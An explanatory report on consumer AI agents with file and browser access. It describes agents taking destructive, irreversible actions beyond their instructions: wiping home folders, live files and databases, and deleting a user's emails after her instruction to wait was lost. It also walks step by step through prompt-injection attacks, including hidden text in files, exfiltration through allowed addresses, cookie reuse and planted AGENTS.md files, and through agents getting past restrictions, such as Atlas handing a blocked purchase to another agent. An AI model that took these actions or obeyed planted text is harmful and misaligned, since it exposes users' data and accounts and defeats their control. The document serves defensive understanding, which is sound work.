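# Consumer AI agents with file and browser access: prompt injection, destructive actions and how to judge the safeguards

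## What these agents are and what they can touch

A computer-use agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly observing a computer and acting on it, through file tools, a browser, or mouse and keyboard. A chatbot returns text for the person to act on, while an agent opens the files, visits the sites and returns a finished spreadsheet or a completed form. By the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offered such agents to consumers, mostly within the same subscriptions as their chatbots. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent as a system that takes in material from its surroundings, keeps state from one turn to the next, pursues a goal through a sequence of actions, and changes its surroundings through tools or by communicating with other agents.

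### One errand, step by step

The example tasks in Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* include sorting a Downloads folder by type and date, and turning receipts into an expense report. A user might combine similar tasks in one request, asking the agent to tidy the folder, find the hotel receipt in it, and fill in the employer's online expense form.

The language model can only produce text, and an ordinary program around it does everything else. The program sends the model a document containing the maker's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with a tool call, a short structured piece of text that names a tool and its inputs. Here the first call is probably to list the contents of Downloads. The program runs the call and adds the result, perhaps 340 file names, to the end of the document. Then it sends the whole document back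 to the model, which produces the next call.

Most of the file names make the contents clear, but scan0042.pdf does not, so the model requests that file's contents, and the text of a hotel receipt is added to the document. Over the next few calls, the program makes folders for invoices, photos and installers and moves the files into them. The model then requests the expense form in a browser, receives the page's fields, and issues calls to type in the hotel's name, the date and the amount. When it reads the page again, it finds that the site has rejected the date because the day must come before the month. The model retypes the date and reads the page once more. Depending on the user's settings, the agent then presses Submit or leaves that to the user.

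An agent observes, chooses an action, acts and observes again, in a loop that can run for hours on a large job. It chooses each action based on what it last observed rather than following a sequence written in advance, so it can cope with a website its developers never saw. This also gives whoever wrote the text it observes some influence over what it does next.

### The channels

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* divides an agent's tools into read tools, which bring content in, and write tools, which change something, for example by creating a calendar invitation, deleting a file, running a command or clicking on the screen. Most channels include both kinds.

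File tools give the agent access to the contents of folders the user has connected. In Cowork, the agent can read, write and permanently delete files in those folders. Opening a local folder or project in ChatGPT's desktop app gives the agent much the same access. When an agent reads a file, the contents can leave the user's machine. Cowork's cloud sessions open files and process them on Anthropic's servers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* notes that messages and task context may be stored in the cloud even when the work runs locally.

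For jobs that go faster as code, such as converting a hundred images, the agent writes a short program and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks the code can reach. Cowork's sandbox runs on Anthropic's servers, lasts for one session and has no route to the user's home or company network. Code inside it can read and change the files brought into the session and contact any internet address permitted by the rules on outgoing traffic. Anthropic is explicit that the sandbox restricts only this code. Even if the code is perfectly isolated, the agent can still read the user's mail and delete files in a connected folder, because those actions go through other channels.

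A web page can reach the model as page structure or as a screenshot. Page structure is a list of elements, such as paragraphs, links, buttons and form fields with their labels and current values. The agent acts by naming an element, for instance by typing 212.40 into the field labelled Amount. This is quick and exact, but the structure can include text that the page's author has hidden from human readers. A screenshot is a picture of the page, so the model has to work out where a button is and return the coordinates of a click. The screenshot also includes any words inside the images it shows. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, documentation from before the extension took the ChatGPT name, lists both page text and screenshots among the things that can enter the model's context, the document that the loop keeps extending.

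What the agent can change through a browser depends mostly on which accounts are signed in. Anthropic and OpenAI each build a browser into their desktop app. OpenAI keeps its built-in browser's state separate from the user's Chrome profile, although the user can sign in to sites there too. An extension in the user's Chrome works with accounts that are already open, such as Gmail, LinkedIn, Salesforce or a company's internal tools, and those sites register the agent's clicks as the user's. At installation, Chrome may ask the user to let OpenAI's extension read and change all data on all websites, read and change the browsing history on all signed-in devices, and manage downloads. OpenAI adds its own site-by-site prompts on top of these permissions.

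In screen control, the agent sees screenshots and clicks and types in ordinary apps. Vendors often use "computer use" to mean only this mode. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude tries a connector first, then a browser, and uses the screen only when neither fits, because clicking through Slack, for example, is much slower and more error-prone than connecting to it directly. Screen control reaches further than any other channel. The agent sees whatever is visible on the screen, and through an app the user has approved it can open, change or delete files outside the connected folders. There is no sandbox between the agent and the desktop. The user approves apps one at a time, but one app can open another. A link clicked in a mail program will open in Chrome even if the user never approved Chrome, although Anthropic can then keep Claude from seeing the Chrome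 window.

ChatGPT's counterpart is a plugin named Computer. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* gives mild examples, such as finding the over-budget categories in a spreadsheet or starting a Spotify playlist. On a Mac, the plugin needs the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions even to start a playlist.

Connectors link the agent directly to another service, such as email or cloud storage, so it doesn't have to work through a screen. The agent can use them to search an inbox and read shared documents. If a connector has write tools, the agent can also send mail, post messages or delete records. Plugins may bundle several connectors with other components, and in Anthropic's case some include a small server that runs on the user's computer with the same permissions as any other program there. In ChatGPT Work, a connected app can also start a task. OpenAI lists new Gmail messages,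 new Slack messages and activity in a GitHub repository as possible triggers. If a user sets up a task that runs on incoming mail, a stranger who knows the address may be able to start the agent by emailing it while nobody is watching.

### One stream of text

In the expense errand, the maker's instructions, the user's request, the receipt and the web form all ended up in one document. The model processes it as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Screenshots are converted into a form the model can process and added to the same sequence.

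The surrounding program marks which text came from the user and which came from a tool, and makers train their models to give those markers weight. But the markers are themselves part of the input, and training only makes the model likely to respect them, with nothing to enforce it. An ordinary mail program can display the words "delete all messages" without harm because nothing connects the body of a message to the Delete command. In a language model, all the text in the input affects the output, so the model may follow a sentence phrased as an order, whoever wrote it.

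The agent can't ignore every instruction it finds in a page or file. If an expense form tells users to put the day before the month, the agent must comply to complete the task. Hostile instructions arrive through the same pages and files and are phrased in the same way.

Chu sorted 116 papers on agent security by the part of the system they concern, and attributes every surveyed attack on the tool layer to "principal trust inversion". A principal is a party on whose behalf an agent acts, so the phrase roughly means that outside content gets the authority that belongs to the user. This explanation fits how the attacks work, but the claim that it covers every surveyed attack deserves some caution because one person sorted the papers and no second rater checked the results.

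### Two failures and the question that separates them

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in content the agent reads, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of the user. Some writers call this form "indirect". A destructive action removes or overwrites data, or changes an account, in a way the user cannot easily reverse. The two overlap, since an agent under an attacker's influence may well delete data, but an agent can also take a destructive action by mistake, with no attacker involved.

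Suppose a PDF brochure in the Downloads folder contains a line in tiny type telling AI assistants to upload every invoice they can find to a certain address. If the agent complies, that is prompt injection, and the result is exfiltration, which means sending the user's data to someone who should not have it. An agent can also do damage when every instruction comes from the user. For example, it might mistake contract.pdf and contract (1).pdf for duplicates and delete the second, losing the only signed copy.

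The answer also determines which remedies can help. A filter for hostile text would not protect the contract, because there is no hostile text in that case. A backup would restore the contract, but it can't retrieve invoices that a stranger already has.

Anthropic says an injection can succeed only if two conditions hold: the agent reads content from outside the trust boundary, and it can act in ways that hurt the user. The trust boundary separates sources the user controls or trusts from content a stranger could have written. Anthropic then makes the weaker claim that attacks become "more difficult" if one condition is missing. The weaker claim is better to plan by, because neither condition is easy to rule out. Anthropic lists personal files and company communications as sources inside the boundary, but strangers wrote many of the personal files in a Downloads folder, and company email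 often quotes outsiders.

An agent's capacity to do harm is also hard to judge. Opening a web address can send data as well as retrieve it, because the address itself can contain data that reaches whoever runs the site. Chu argues more generally that harm in these systems arises from a combination of authorised actions, not from any single one. A user who lets the agent read mail and open web pages has approved two actions that each seem harmless but together make a leak possible.

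The expense errand meets both conditions, since the receipt came from outside and the form sits behind the user's login. An agent that summarises public web pages, without logins or file access, reads plenty of text written by strangers but can do little with it. If an agent reorganises notes and reads only what the user typed, it may have full power to delete them, but an attacker has no way to give it instructions. It can still destroy the notes by mistake, because a destructive error requires only the ability to act.

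### The products in December 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Cowork in January 2026. According to its launch post, *Cowork*, users chose which folders and connectors Claude could see, and added a separate extension, Claude in Chrome, for browser tasks. On March 23, Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) introduced screen control as a research preview for the Pro and Max plans. Screen control is now in beta on macOS and Windows for Pro, Max and Ultra, but is not available on Team or Enterprise. Cowork itself comes with every paid plan and works from the desktop, the web and a phone. Since October 6, new tasks on the individual plans run in the cloud. The desktop app has its own browser, so Claude in Chrome is now optional there. The extension's side panel opens a Cowork session next to the page, and Anthropic recommends it for jobs such as comparing open tabs or copying details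 from a page into a form.

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work on July 9, 2026. It replaced ChatGPT agent, which dated from July 2025 and worked inside its own virtual computer, according to Quick Online Tips' *How to Use ChatGPT Agent (Now ChatGPT Work)* (2026). ChatGPT Work runs in the cloud on the web and on phones, but the desktop app also has a local mode. Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* reports that in this mode the agent works directly on the user's machine, across files and apps, with full control of the screen. The desktop version is available on every plan, including the free one.

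OpenAI also launched its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025 and discontinued it within a year. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set August 9, 2026 as the last day and directed users to the desktop app and the Chrome extension. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that Atlas no longer receives updates.

The extension took over most of its functions in an upgrade on October 15 (International Business Times, *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*). ChatGPT can read across the user's open tabs in Chat mode and control them in Work mode to send messages, fill in forms and download files. The extension is available on all plans, also runs in Edge, Brave and Opera, and had about 7 million users at the time of the upgrade. NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Can Now Fill Out Forms And Send Messages In Chrome* (2026) cites an OpenAI sample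 request for ChatGPT to fill in a registration form and "stop before submitting".

Google's equivalent is auto browse, a feature of Gemini in Chrome released earlier in 2026. It navigates websites on its own, fills in forms, compares prices and makes bookings, but asks for confirmation before some sensitive steps. Hindustan Times' *Google Chrome can turn your desktop or Android device* gives the daily limits in India as 20 multi-step requests on the AI Pro plan and 200 on AI Ultra. Google extended auto browse to AI Plus subscribers in the United States and India on December 4 (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*).

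Perplexity's Comet is a complete browser with a built-in assistant. The assistant becomes an agent when it can control the browser, and in September 2026 Perplexity made that control depend on credits for Perplexity Computer, its cloud-based agent. Cubbins (2026), in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*, reported complaints from Pro subscribers who already paid. Perplexity has also added "teammates" to Computer, which are agents that work around the clock and notify the user when a decision is due. The plan that includes them costs $200 a month, according to Engadget's *Perplexity's 'teammates' are the company's AI agents for daily work tasks*.

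In late 2025, Microsoft began previewing Copilot Actions, an agent that can work with websites in its Edge browser and local files in Windows. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025 under another name. It runs on the user's computer, takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can run commands, edit files and operate a browser. The user chooses which language model it uses. These descriptions date from late 2025 and early 2026, so details may have changed.

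## How text in a page or file takes over an agent

An attacker can carry out a prompt injection without breaking into anything. The attacker puts instructions in a page or file that an agent is likely to read. When a user asks for something ordinary and the agent reads that text, it follows the attacker's instructions with the user's own permissions.

### The stages of an attack

The attacker first plants the text. They can put it on their own website, but posting on somebody else's is often enough. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish attackers who control a whole page, such as the creator of a Google Form, from those who can add only part of one, such as a Reddit comment. Emails, calendar invitations and shared documents also work. Attackers hide the text from people by setting it at zero size, switching off its display in the page's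 styling code, or putting it in parts of the code that a browser doesn't show. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists 22 techniques for building and hiding such text, all from live websites. At this point the user sees a normal page or document, or an unopened email.

The agent then reads the text during a legitimate task. In many published demonstrations, the user asks only for a summary of a page or an inbox. The user sees the agent open exactly what they told it to open.

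The agent's goal then changes. The planted text is now in the same document as the user's request, and the model's next tool call serves the attacker. Attackers can plant a direct order to ignore the user, but they can also use less obvious methods. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a test in which a planted passage redefined "summarise", so that a later request for a summary triggered the attacker's steps. Nothing on the screen shows the change, so the user can notice it only afterwards, if the agent takes a step that doesn't belong in the task.

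The agent carries out the harmful action with tools it already has. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, grades the danger by which capabilities the attacker can combine. Planted text alone can lead the agent to tell the user something false. If the agent can also contact outside addresses, it can leak the conversation, and if it can load the user's private pages as well, it can leak those. The leak may look like harmless browsing. In one test, the agent put private data into an invented address under Wikipedia's domain, where anyone watching the unencrypted address lookup could read it. In another, it added the data to a Google search containing rare terms, and an attacker can monitor searches for those terms through Google's reporting tool for site owners. An attentive user might see a tab open briefly, or a search they never asked for.

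The attack stays hidden if the agent then returns to the user's task, or appears to. One of the texts Trail of Bits planted included a bland, false summary for the agent to display. The user still gets a plausible answer, so a satisfactory result is poor evidence that nothing else happened.

### PromptArmor's attack on Claude Cowork

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* documented a complete attack on Cowork two days after Anthropic launched it as a research preview in January 2026. PromptArmor sells monitoring of the AI products that companies buy, so it has an interest in alarming results, but it published the attack step by step.

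In the test, the user had connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property papers, including appraisals and loan estimates. The user then uploaded a document from the internet that appeared to be a skill, a file of reusable instructions for a particular kind of job. People share skills online, so downloading one isn't reckless. The document was a Word file that looked like plain text. The testers had added instructions in one-point white type on a white background, with the line spacing set to a tenth of normal, so someone scrolling through it would have seen nothing odd.

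The user asked Cowork to analyse the files using the skill. Claude opened the document with a tool that extracts text from Word files regardless of its size or colour, so the model received the invisible passage too. The passage contained instructions to run a short command that would upload the largest available file to Anthropic's own file service. It also supplied the key for the upload, a string of characters that identifies the account behind a request. The key belonged to the attacker, so when Claude ran the command, it uploaded a loan estimate from the user's folder to the attacker's Anthropic account, where the attacker could ask Claude questions about it. The file contained financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers.

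Cowork never asked for approval. It did show a block labelled "Running command", which a user could have expanded to read the upload request. Few people who want help with property papers would expand it, and even fewer would recognise that the key wasn't theirs.

The sandbox was working throughout the attack. Claude ran the command inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, whose egress rules blocked almost every internet address but allowed Anthropic's own. Such rules check the address a request is sent to, but not whose account receives the data. Anthropic's file service has the same address for every customer, including the attacker, so the upload of the stolen data passed the check. Claude could reach the loan estimate because the user had connected the folder. The same theft is possible wherever the rules allow an address at which strangers can also hold accounts, as they can with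 most cloud storage.

PromptArmor ran this chain against Claude Haiku, Anthropic's weakest model. In a separate test, a user building an AI tool uploaded a malicious integration guide, and Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, sent customer records out by the same route. Using a stronger model therefore didn't rule out the attack, although single successes don't show how often it would work.

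Before Cowork existed, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found the flaw in Claude's chat product and reported it to Anthropic, which, according to PromptArmor, acknowledged it but didn't fix it. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* is more cautious, saying that Anthropic "allegedly" never fixed it. PromptArmor's page doesn't mention a reply from Anthropic to the Cowork demonstration or a later fix, so it is unclear whether files can still be stolen this way. New Cowork tasks on individual plans now run in the cloud, so the January attack may no longer work step for step. But moving the sandbox wouldn't fix the flaw by itself, because the file left through an address that the rules allowed.

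### Why a signed-in browser is a special case

An agent in a browser has more ways to send data out, and it also gets around the same-origin policy, which protects ordinary browsing. Under this policy, a script on one website cannot read data that belongs to another. An origin is the combination of a page's scheme (http or https), host name and port number. All three must match, so even the http and https versions of the same page count as different origins. A recipe site in one tab therefore can't read the bank statement in the next, even though the same person has both open.

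The policy restricts scripts but not people. If someone copies an account number from the bank's page and pastes it into a form elsewhere, the browser treats that as the person's own decision. An agent moves data in much the same way, since it reads the bank's page, keeps the contents in its history, and can type them into a page from a different origin ten steps later. Wang and colleagues say the planted text is in effect a script for the agent. The browser would have stopped a real script, but it has no rule against an agent reading one page and writing on another.

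Browsers also store cookies, small pieces of data that keep a person signed in. Trail of Bits found that the browsers it tested automatically reused them for the agent's requests. Planted text on a public page can therefore lead the agent to a private page and then to an address the attacker controls. Trail of Bits doesn't name the products because their makers declined to coordinate the disclosure.

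To measure leaks of this type, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark that pairs ten kinds of page holding private data with five kinds of page that might receive it. Most of the pages were synthetic. They tested five agentic browsers and six language models, and report that data consistently crossed between sites at "non-trivial" rates. Some leaks involved no attacker. For example, a page may display part of another site inside a frame. If the user asks the agent to summarise the page and put the summary in a text box there, the agent may include private text from the frame, which the page's owner can then read.

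A page can also lead an agent to sign the user in to an attacker's account. Trail of Bits built one that did this silently. A user who mistook the account for their own might then enter private information there.

Researchers have proposed rules that restore the separation between sites, but some attacks take place within a single site. Trail of Bits sent a hostile direct message to an Instagram user. When the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the agent collected contact names or snippets of other messages for the attacker. The hostile message and the private ones were on the same site, and an agent with a tool for using the page could send the data out through Instagram's own chat. An email inbox also mixes strangers' text with private text.

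### From one email to several accounts

Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack that began with an email. Researchers at Zenity, an AI security company, sent a test victim a friendly message about meeting for coffee. It also contained hidden text, fake turns of a conversation with Claude, and instructions inside an image. The victim never opened the message, but Claude read it when they asked for a summary of their latest emails.

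Claude in Chrome can run JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, on the page it is viewing. It refused to run openly hostile code, so the researchers' text instead asked for a random identifier from a software package on an outside server. The request looked harmless, and Claude never read the package's code. The package returned a proper identifier, but it also copied the contents of the Gmail inbox and sent them to the researchers.

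While Claude delivered the summary, the researchers used the same access to share every file in the victim's Google Drive with an outside account, which would still be able to open them after the victim changed their password. They also took over the victim's Slack, X and Claude.ai accounts. Those services email a sign-in code or link when someone claims to have lost access, and the script could read it in the victim's Gmail.

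Setting Claude to ask before acting didn't prevent the email attack, because the JavaScript tool needed no approval for the site it ran on. To reach Google Drive, the agent added Drive to the plan it presented for consent, which looked to the user like a reasonable plan to read some email and help with some files.

Zenity reported its findings to Anthropic on December 27, 2025 and January 12, 2026. Anthropic closed the first report as "informative" and ruled the second ineligible for its vulnerability disclosure programme. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, which covered Zenity's publication in August 2026, listed the weaknesses as still unpatched. It also described an attack on ChatGPT Atlas in which a comment on X led the agent to fill an Amazon basket and change the delivery address. OpenAI's restrictions kept Atlas from clicking the final purchase button, so Atlas got Rufus,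 Amazon's AI assistant, to place the order. OpenAI has since discontinued Atlas, but any agent that can write to another agent could use the same workaround.

Zenity's attack on Claude stole data but deleted nothing. Injection can also cause destruction. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that in its own attack tests of the Chrome extension, before it added new defences, a hostile email had led Claude to delete the user's messages. Zenity showed heavier damage with other products at the Black Hat security conference in 2026. According to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, Gemini in Chrome deleted running servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account, and the agent in Microsoft's Edge corrupted an entire database. Both products had safeguards meant to block access to programs on the user's own machine, but Zenity quickly got around them.

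### An attack in the form of a game

In June 2026, the browser-security firm LayerX published a test that relied on changing how the agent understood its situation. The user asked an agent to solve a puzzle on a web page that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once the agent had learned that wrong moves win, the game sent it to an address that redirected to the user's work repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and had it copy a set of login credentials. To finish the game, the agent had to send the credentials to the attacker.

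LayerX tried this on the browsers ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma, and on Anthropic's Chrome extension. All six agents handed over the credentials, and none flagged the step as a breach of its rules. LayerX's explanation is that an agent applies its safety training to situations it treats as real, but can be led to apply the logic of a game instead. Someone watching the screen would have seen the agent jump to GitHub and then celebrate its win.

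The set-up favoured the attacker, because the user had told the agent to play, which meant following the page's instructions. An agent told to summarise a page has less reason to obey instructions on it. The credentials were also a harmless text file in a controlled environment, and a result of six out of six doesn't show how often any single product would fail. According to LayerX, as reported by Mascellino (2026) in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, OpenAI fixed the problem, Perplexity closed the report without acting, the three smaller companies didn't respond, and Anthropic attempted a patch that failed.

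### A hijack in the middle of a task

Zenity's agent returned to the user's task after the theft. *WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) requires this return, counting an attack as successful only if the agent starts the user's task, enters a restricted area, completes the attacker's goal there, and then goes back and finishes the user's task.

They first checked whether agents could be diverted without losing the original task. In a simulated website, they planted a single plain instruction to take a detour of one or several steps. They used tasks with navigation depths of 6 and 10, and ran each setting 50 times. In every setting, some runs took the detour and then resumed the task. Longer detours succeeded less often, which is why the full attack spreads the work over three planted texts.

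The *lure*, on the first page the agent visits, is a harmless navigation hint that seems to help with the task. The *inertia* text, further along the route, presents the attacker's goal as something the agent must do before it can complete the user's. By then the agent has a record of following these hints without trouble. The *payload*, at the entrance to the restricted area, contains the instruction to take the harmful action and then return to the user's task. A language model writes all three texts in the style of the agent's standing instructions, using titles, links or file names visible on the page to make each request plausible.

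Liu and colleagues tested the design in a simulated web browser and a simulated file browser, both extensions of existing security benchmarks, and report a high success rate in each. Standard defences lowered that rate only by severely impairing the agent's ordinary work. They attribute this to the difficulty of removing the attacker's goal once the agent regards it as a step in the user's task. Agents also became easier to divert the deeper they had navigated, so long tasks may be riskier to delegate.

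The attacker in this study has some advantages over a stranger who sends the user an email. The attacker doesn't know the user's exact task, but knows the layout of the area where the agent works and can plant text at up to three points along a route they choose. An attacker might have that knowledge and access on a forum or in a shared folder, but would have to guess much more about a private inbox.

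### Files that agents read as instructions

In the attacks described so far, the attacker had to get the agent to treat outside text as instructions. With coding agents, which write and run software, an attacker can skip that step because these agents already read certain files as instructions. Developers put a file named AGENTS.md in a project folder to explain how to work on the project, and OpenAI's Codex reads it at the start of a session. Anthropic's Claude Code has an equivalent named CLAUDE.md, and since September 2026 it has also read AGENTS.md where no CLAUDE.md exists (Cornelißen, 2026, *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*).

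On October 22, 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported a hostile AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. A coding agent working in that folder had followed the file's instructions and tried to install function-color, a known malicious software package. Forever's monitoring software stopped the installation before any code ran. The file looked like dull engineering notes, and nobody knew how it had got there.

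Forever's researchers suspect that the customer's file came from a web page, because a page can save a file with any name and contents to Downloads without a click. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the news site BleepingComputer checked a demonstration of this step with harmless contents. This shows that the method works, but not that the customer's file arrived that way. Operating systems warn people before they open a program from the internet, but a text file triggers no such warning, and the user would probably never notice the file in a crowded Downloads folder.

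When the researchers then ran the attack themselves, Codex followed the planted instructions in more than 90% of attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. Whatever task the user set, Codex first changed its own settings and then installed the package. Those settings apply to the whole computer, so later sessions in other folders would run the attacker's command too. The file's 13 KB length helped, since Codex refused a short request to install the same package.

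Claude Code resisted better and required a different attack. The researchers wrote a CLAUDE.md file that presented a settings change as the setup for a company's internal gateway. The change sent Claude Code's traffic, including the user's login token, to a server they controlled. Claude made the change in about 50% of attempts, and the researchers could use the token to take over the account.

Cornelißen points out that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures. The tests covered coding agents, so the percentages don't carry over to an office product such as Cowork. Working in Downloads is common enough, though, as about half of Forever's customers had run a coding agent there.

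### Attacks outside the laboratory

Researchers or vendors staged every attack described above except the one in the file on that customer's machine. Evidence from the open web consists mostly of planted text, with no record of what any agent did after reading it.

On March 3, 2026, Unit 42 reported finding malicious websites with hidden text meant to cause unauthorised payments, leak sensitive information or destroy data. Earlier discoveries had been mostly trivial, such as hidden requests in CVs to recommend the candidate. Unit 42 also found a page advertising "military glasses" with hidden text intended to make an AI reviewer approve the scam. It believes this is the first reported case of its kind, but knows of no confirmed case in which the technique worked against a reviewing system in actual use. Unit 42 has little information about which attacks succeed, so its severity ratings, including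 "critical", reflect what the attacker intended.

Later reports by Google and the security company Forcepoint support this. Both found planted instructions on public pages, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google drew on a store of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month, focused on static sites such as blogs and forums, and left out social media. A search of public pages can't count hostile emails or shared documents, which matter more to someone whose agent reads their inbox.

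Khodayari (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, tested whether models comply with text of this kind. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of cases when they received a page as plain text, and less often when the input preserved the page's structure. Much of the injected text on the web today would therefore probably fail against a given agent. An attacker who writes for one product and tests the text on it first, as PromptArmor and Zenity did, can expect to succeed more often.

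The AGENTS.md case comes closest to a confirmed hijack in ordinary use, since a real agent on a real computer had begun to carry out the attacker's instructions. It was discovered because software was monitoring the agent's actions. Most consumers have no such software, and a victim who receives the summary they asked for has little reason to report a theft, so the small number of known cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare.

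## How agents delete files by mistake, and what can be recovered

An agent can also delete a folder with no attacker involved. During 2026, users reported that agents had wiped their files, mail or databases during ordinary tasks. Most of these accounts come from the people who lost the data, often in social media posts, and no one else has verified them. OpenAI did investigate a handful of reports about its own product and identified a common cause.

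### Commands aimed at the wrong place

Many of the losses involve `rm -rf`, a Mac and Linux command that deletes a folder and everything inside it without a confirmation prompt. The command deletes whatever is at the path (the folder's written address) it is given. If an agent is right to delete something but gets the path wrong, it can delete a folder unrelated to the task.

In February, the developer Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. Landymore reports in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* that Claude wrote a script that ran `rm -rf` on a folder it took to be separate and empty. The folder was actually the existing photo folder, which held 15 years of pictures from his wife's camera. Davidov couldn't find the photos in the computer's bin or in iCloud, Apple's online storage. Apple's support staff then told him about a feature that returns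 iCloud to an earlier state, and he got the photos back. The account is Davidov's own and includes a screenshot of Claude's admission. Claude could have caught the mistake by first listing the folder's contents, which takes one tool call.

OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, and reports of deleted home folders began the next day. A home folder holds nearly everything a person keeps on a computer. The investor Matt Shumer had given the model a clean-up task in the coding agent Codex. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026), which relies on his account, a second agent reviewing the work got the path wrong and ran `rm -rf` on his home folder. It had deleted most of his files by the time he stopped it. The entry doesn't record how much he recovered.

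Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, gave the cause in a statement that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. `$HOME` holds the path of the user's home folder. Sol would try to point it to a temporary folder, and then mistakenly delete the real home folder. Sottiaux called this an "honest mistake" and wrote that it happened most often with full access on and both the sandbox and automatic review off. He didn't explain why the redefinition failed. The change may have lasted only for the command session that made it, so that `$HOME` meant the real folder again in a new session.

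OpenAI then added safeguards to Codex. On July 16, it extended the list of forced deletion commands that Codex's command-line version always blocks, according to Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026). Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that OpenAI also began guiding users towards safer permission settings. By August 20, Codex also verified the target of a deletion before running it, according to a second-hand report, Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026).

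This kind of mistake predates Sol. In December 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Claude's explanation of how Claude Code had deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. The delete command listed three project folders and then `~/`, shorthand for the home folder.

The same kind of error can empty a database. Integration tests check whether the parts of a program work together, and they often clear a database first to start from a known state. The developer Bruno Lemos said Sol had damaged his live database. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes a screenshot in which the model wrote that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests".

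In August, the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost a 700 GB home directory during a test of deletion safeguards. Agents had been leaving junk in `/tmp`, a folder for temporary files, so he asked Claude for a script that would give each agent its own folder there and empty it afterwards. Claude tested whether dangerous targets, including the home directory, would trigger the script's safeguard, and they did. But the test's clean-up step reused the variable (a named slot for data) in which the test had stored the target's path. That variable still pointed to the home directory, so the clean-up step deleted the directory.

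Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Guillemot stopped the process too late. He had no daily backup, but rebuilt most of the data from code repositories, session logs and other records. Anthropic's software had moved the job from Claude Fable to the weaker Opus 4.8 because it flagged the script as risky. Tom's Hardware speculates that Fable might have detected the reused variable.

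### 540 deletions a second

In September, a developer asked Claude Code to make 11 repairs to software that analysed stock-options data. He told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that ten of the repairs went smoothly. For the last repair, Claude had to rebuild a test copy of the project, and it wrote its own script to delete the old copy.

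That copy contained 614 junctions. In Windows, a junction looks like an ordinary folder but leads to a folder somewhere else, and these led to the live files. The script had a guard against deleting linked folders. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the guard covered the junctions themselves but not the folders nested below them, so the script followed the junctions and deleted the live files.

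The script removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, or about 540 a second. Of the files removed, 7,332 belonged to the old copy and didn't matter, so the developer lost 48,218 live files. Stopping the script after ten seconds would still have left about 5,400 files deleted. A quick reaction can save part of a folder, but nobody can interrupt a command like this before it does damage. The figures come from a Reddit post that is no longer on the site, and TechRadar reports no recovery.

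A user may not notice a mistaken deletion in the first ten seconds. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user says he told Codex to delete unneeded files in a project folder. He realised it was deleting the rest of the drive only when it reached protected files and error messages appeared. He estimates that he lost 700 GB.

Several of these agents had taken precautions. A reviewing agent deleted Shumer's files, a safety test deleted Guillemot's, and the September script had a guard against links. A precaution that an agent writes or runs itself can contain the same kind of error as the work it is meant to protect, so it doesn't replace a copy stored where the agent can't reach it.

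### An instruction that disappeared

In February, the AI agent OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails from the main inbox of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to TechBriefly (2026). She had asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It had performed well for weeks on a small test inbox.

Yue blamed compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of a task grows too long, the surrounding program replaces older parts with a summary. Yue said that her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and that her instruction to wait was lost, leaving the agent with only the goal of cleaning up the inbox. Her explanation fits what happened, although CoClaw points out that OpenClaw's documentation doesn't independently confirm it. If she is right, the weeks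 of good behaviour on the test inbox were little help in predicting the failure, because that inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

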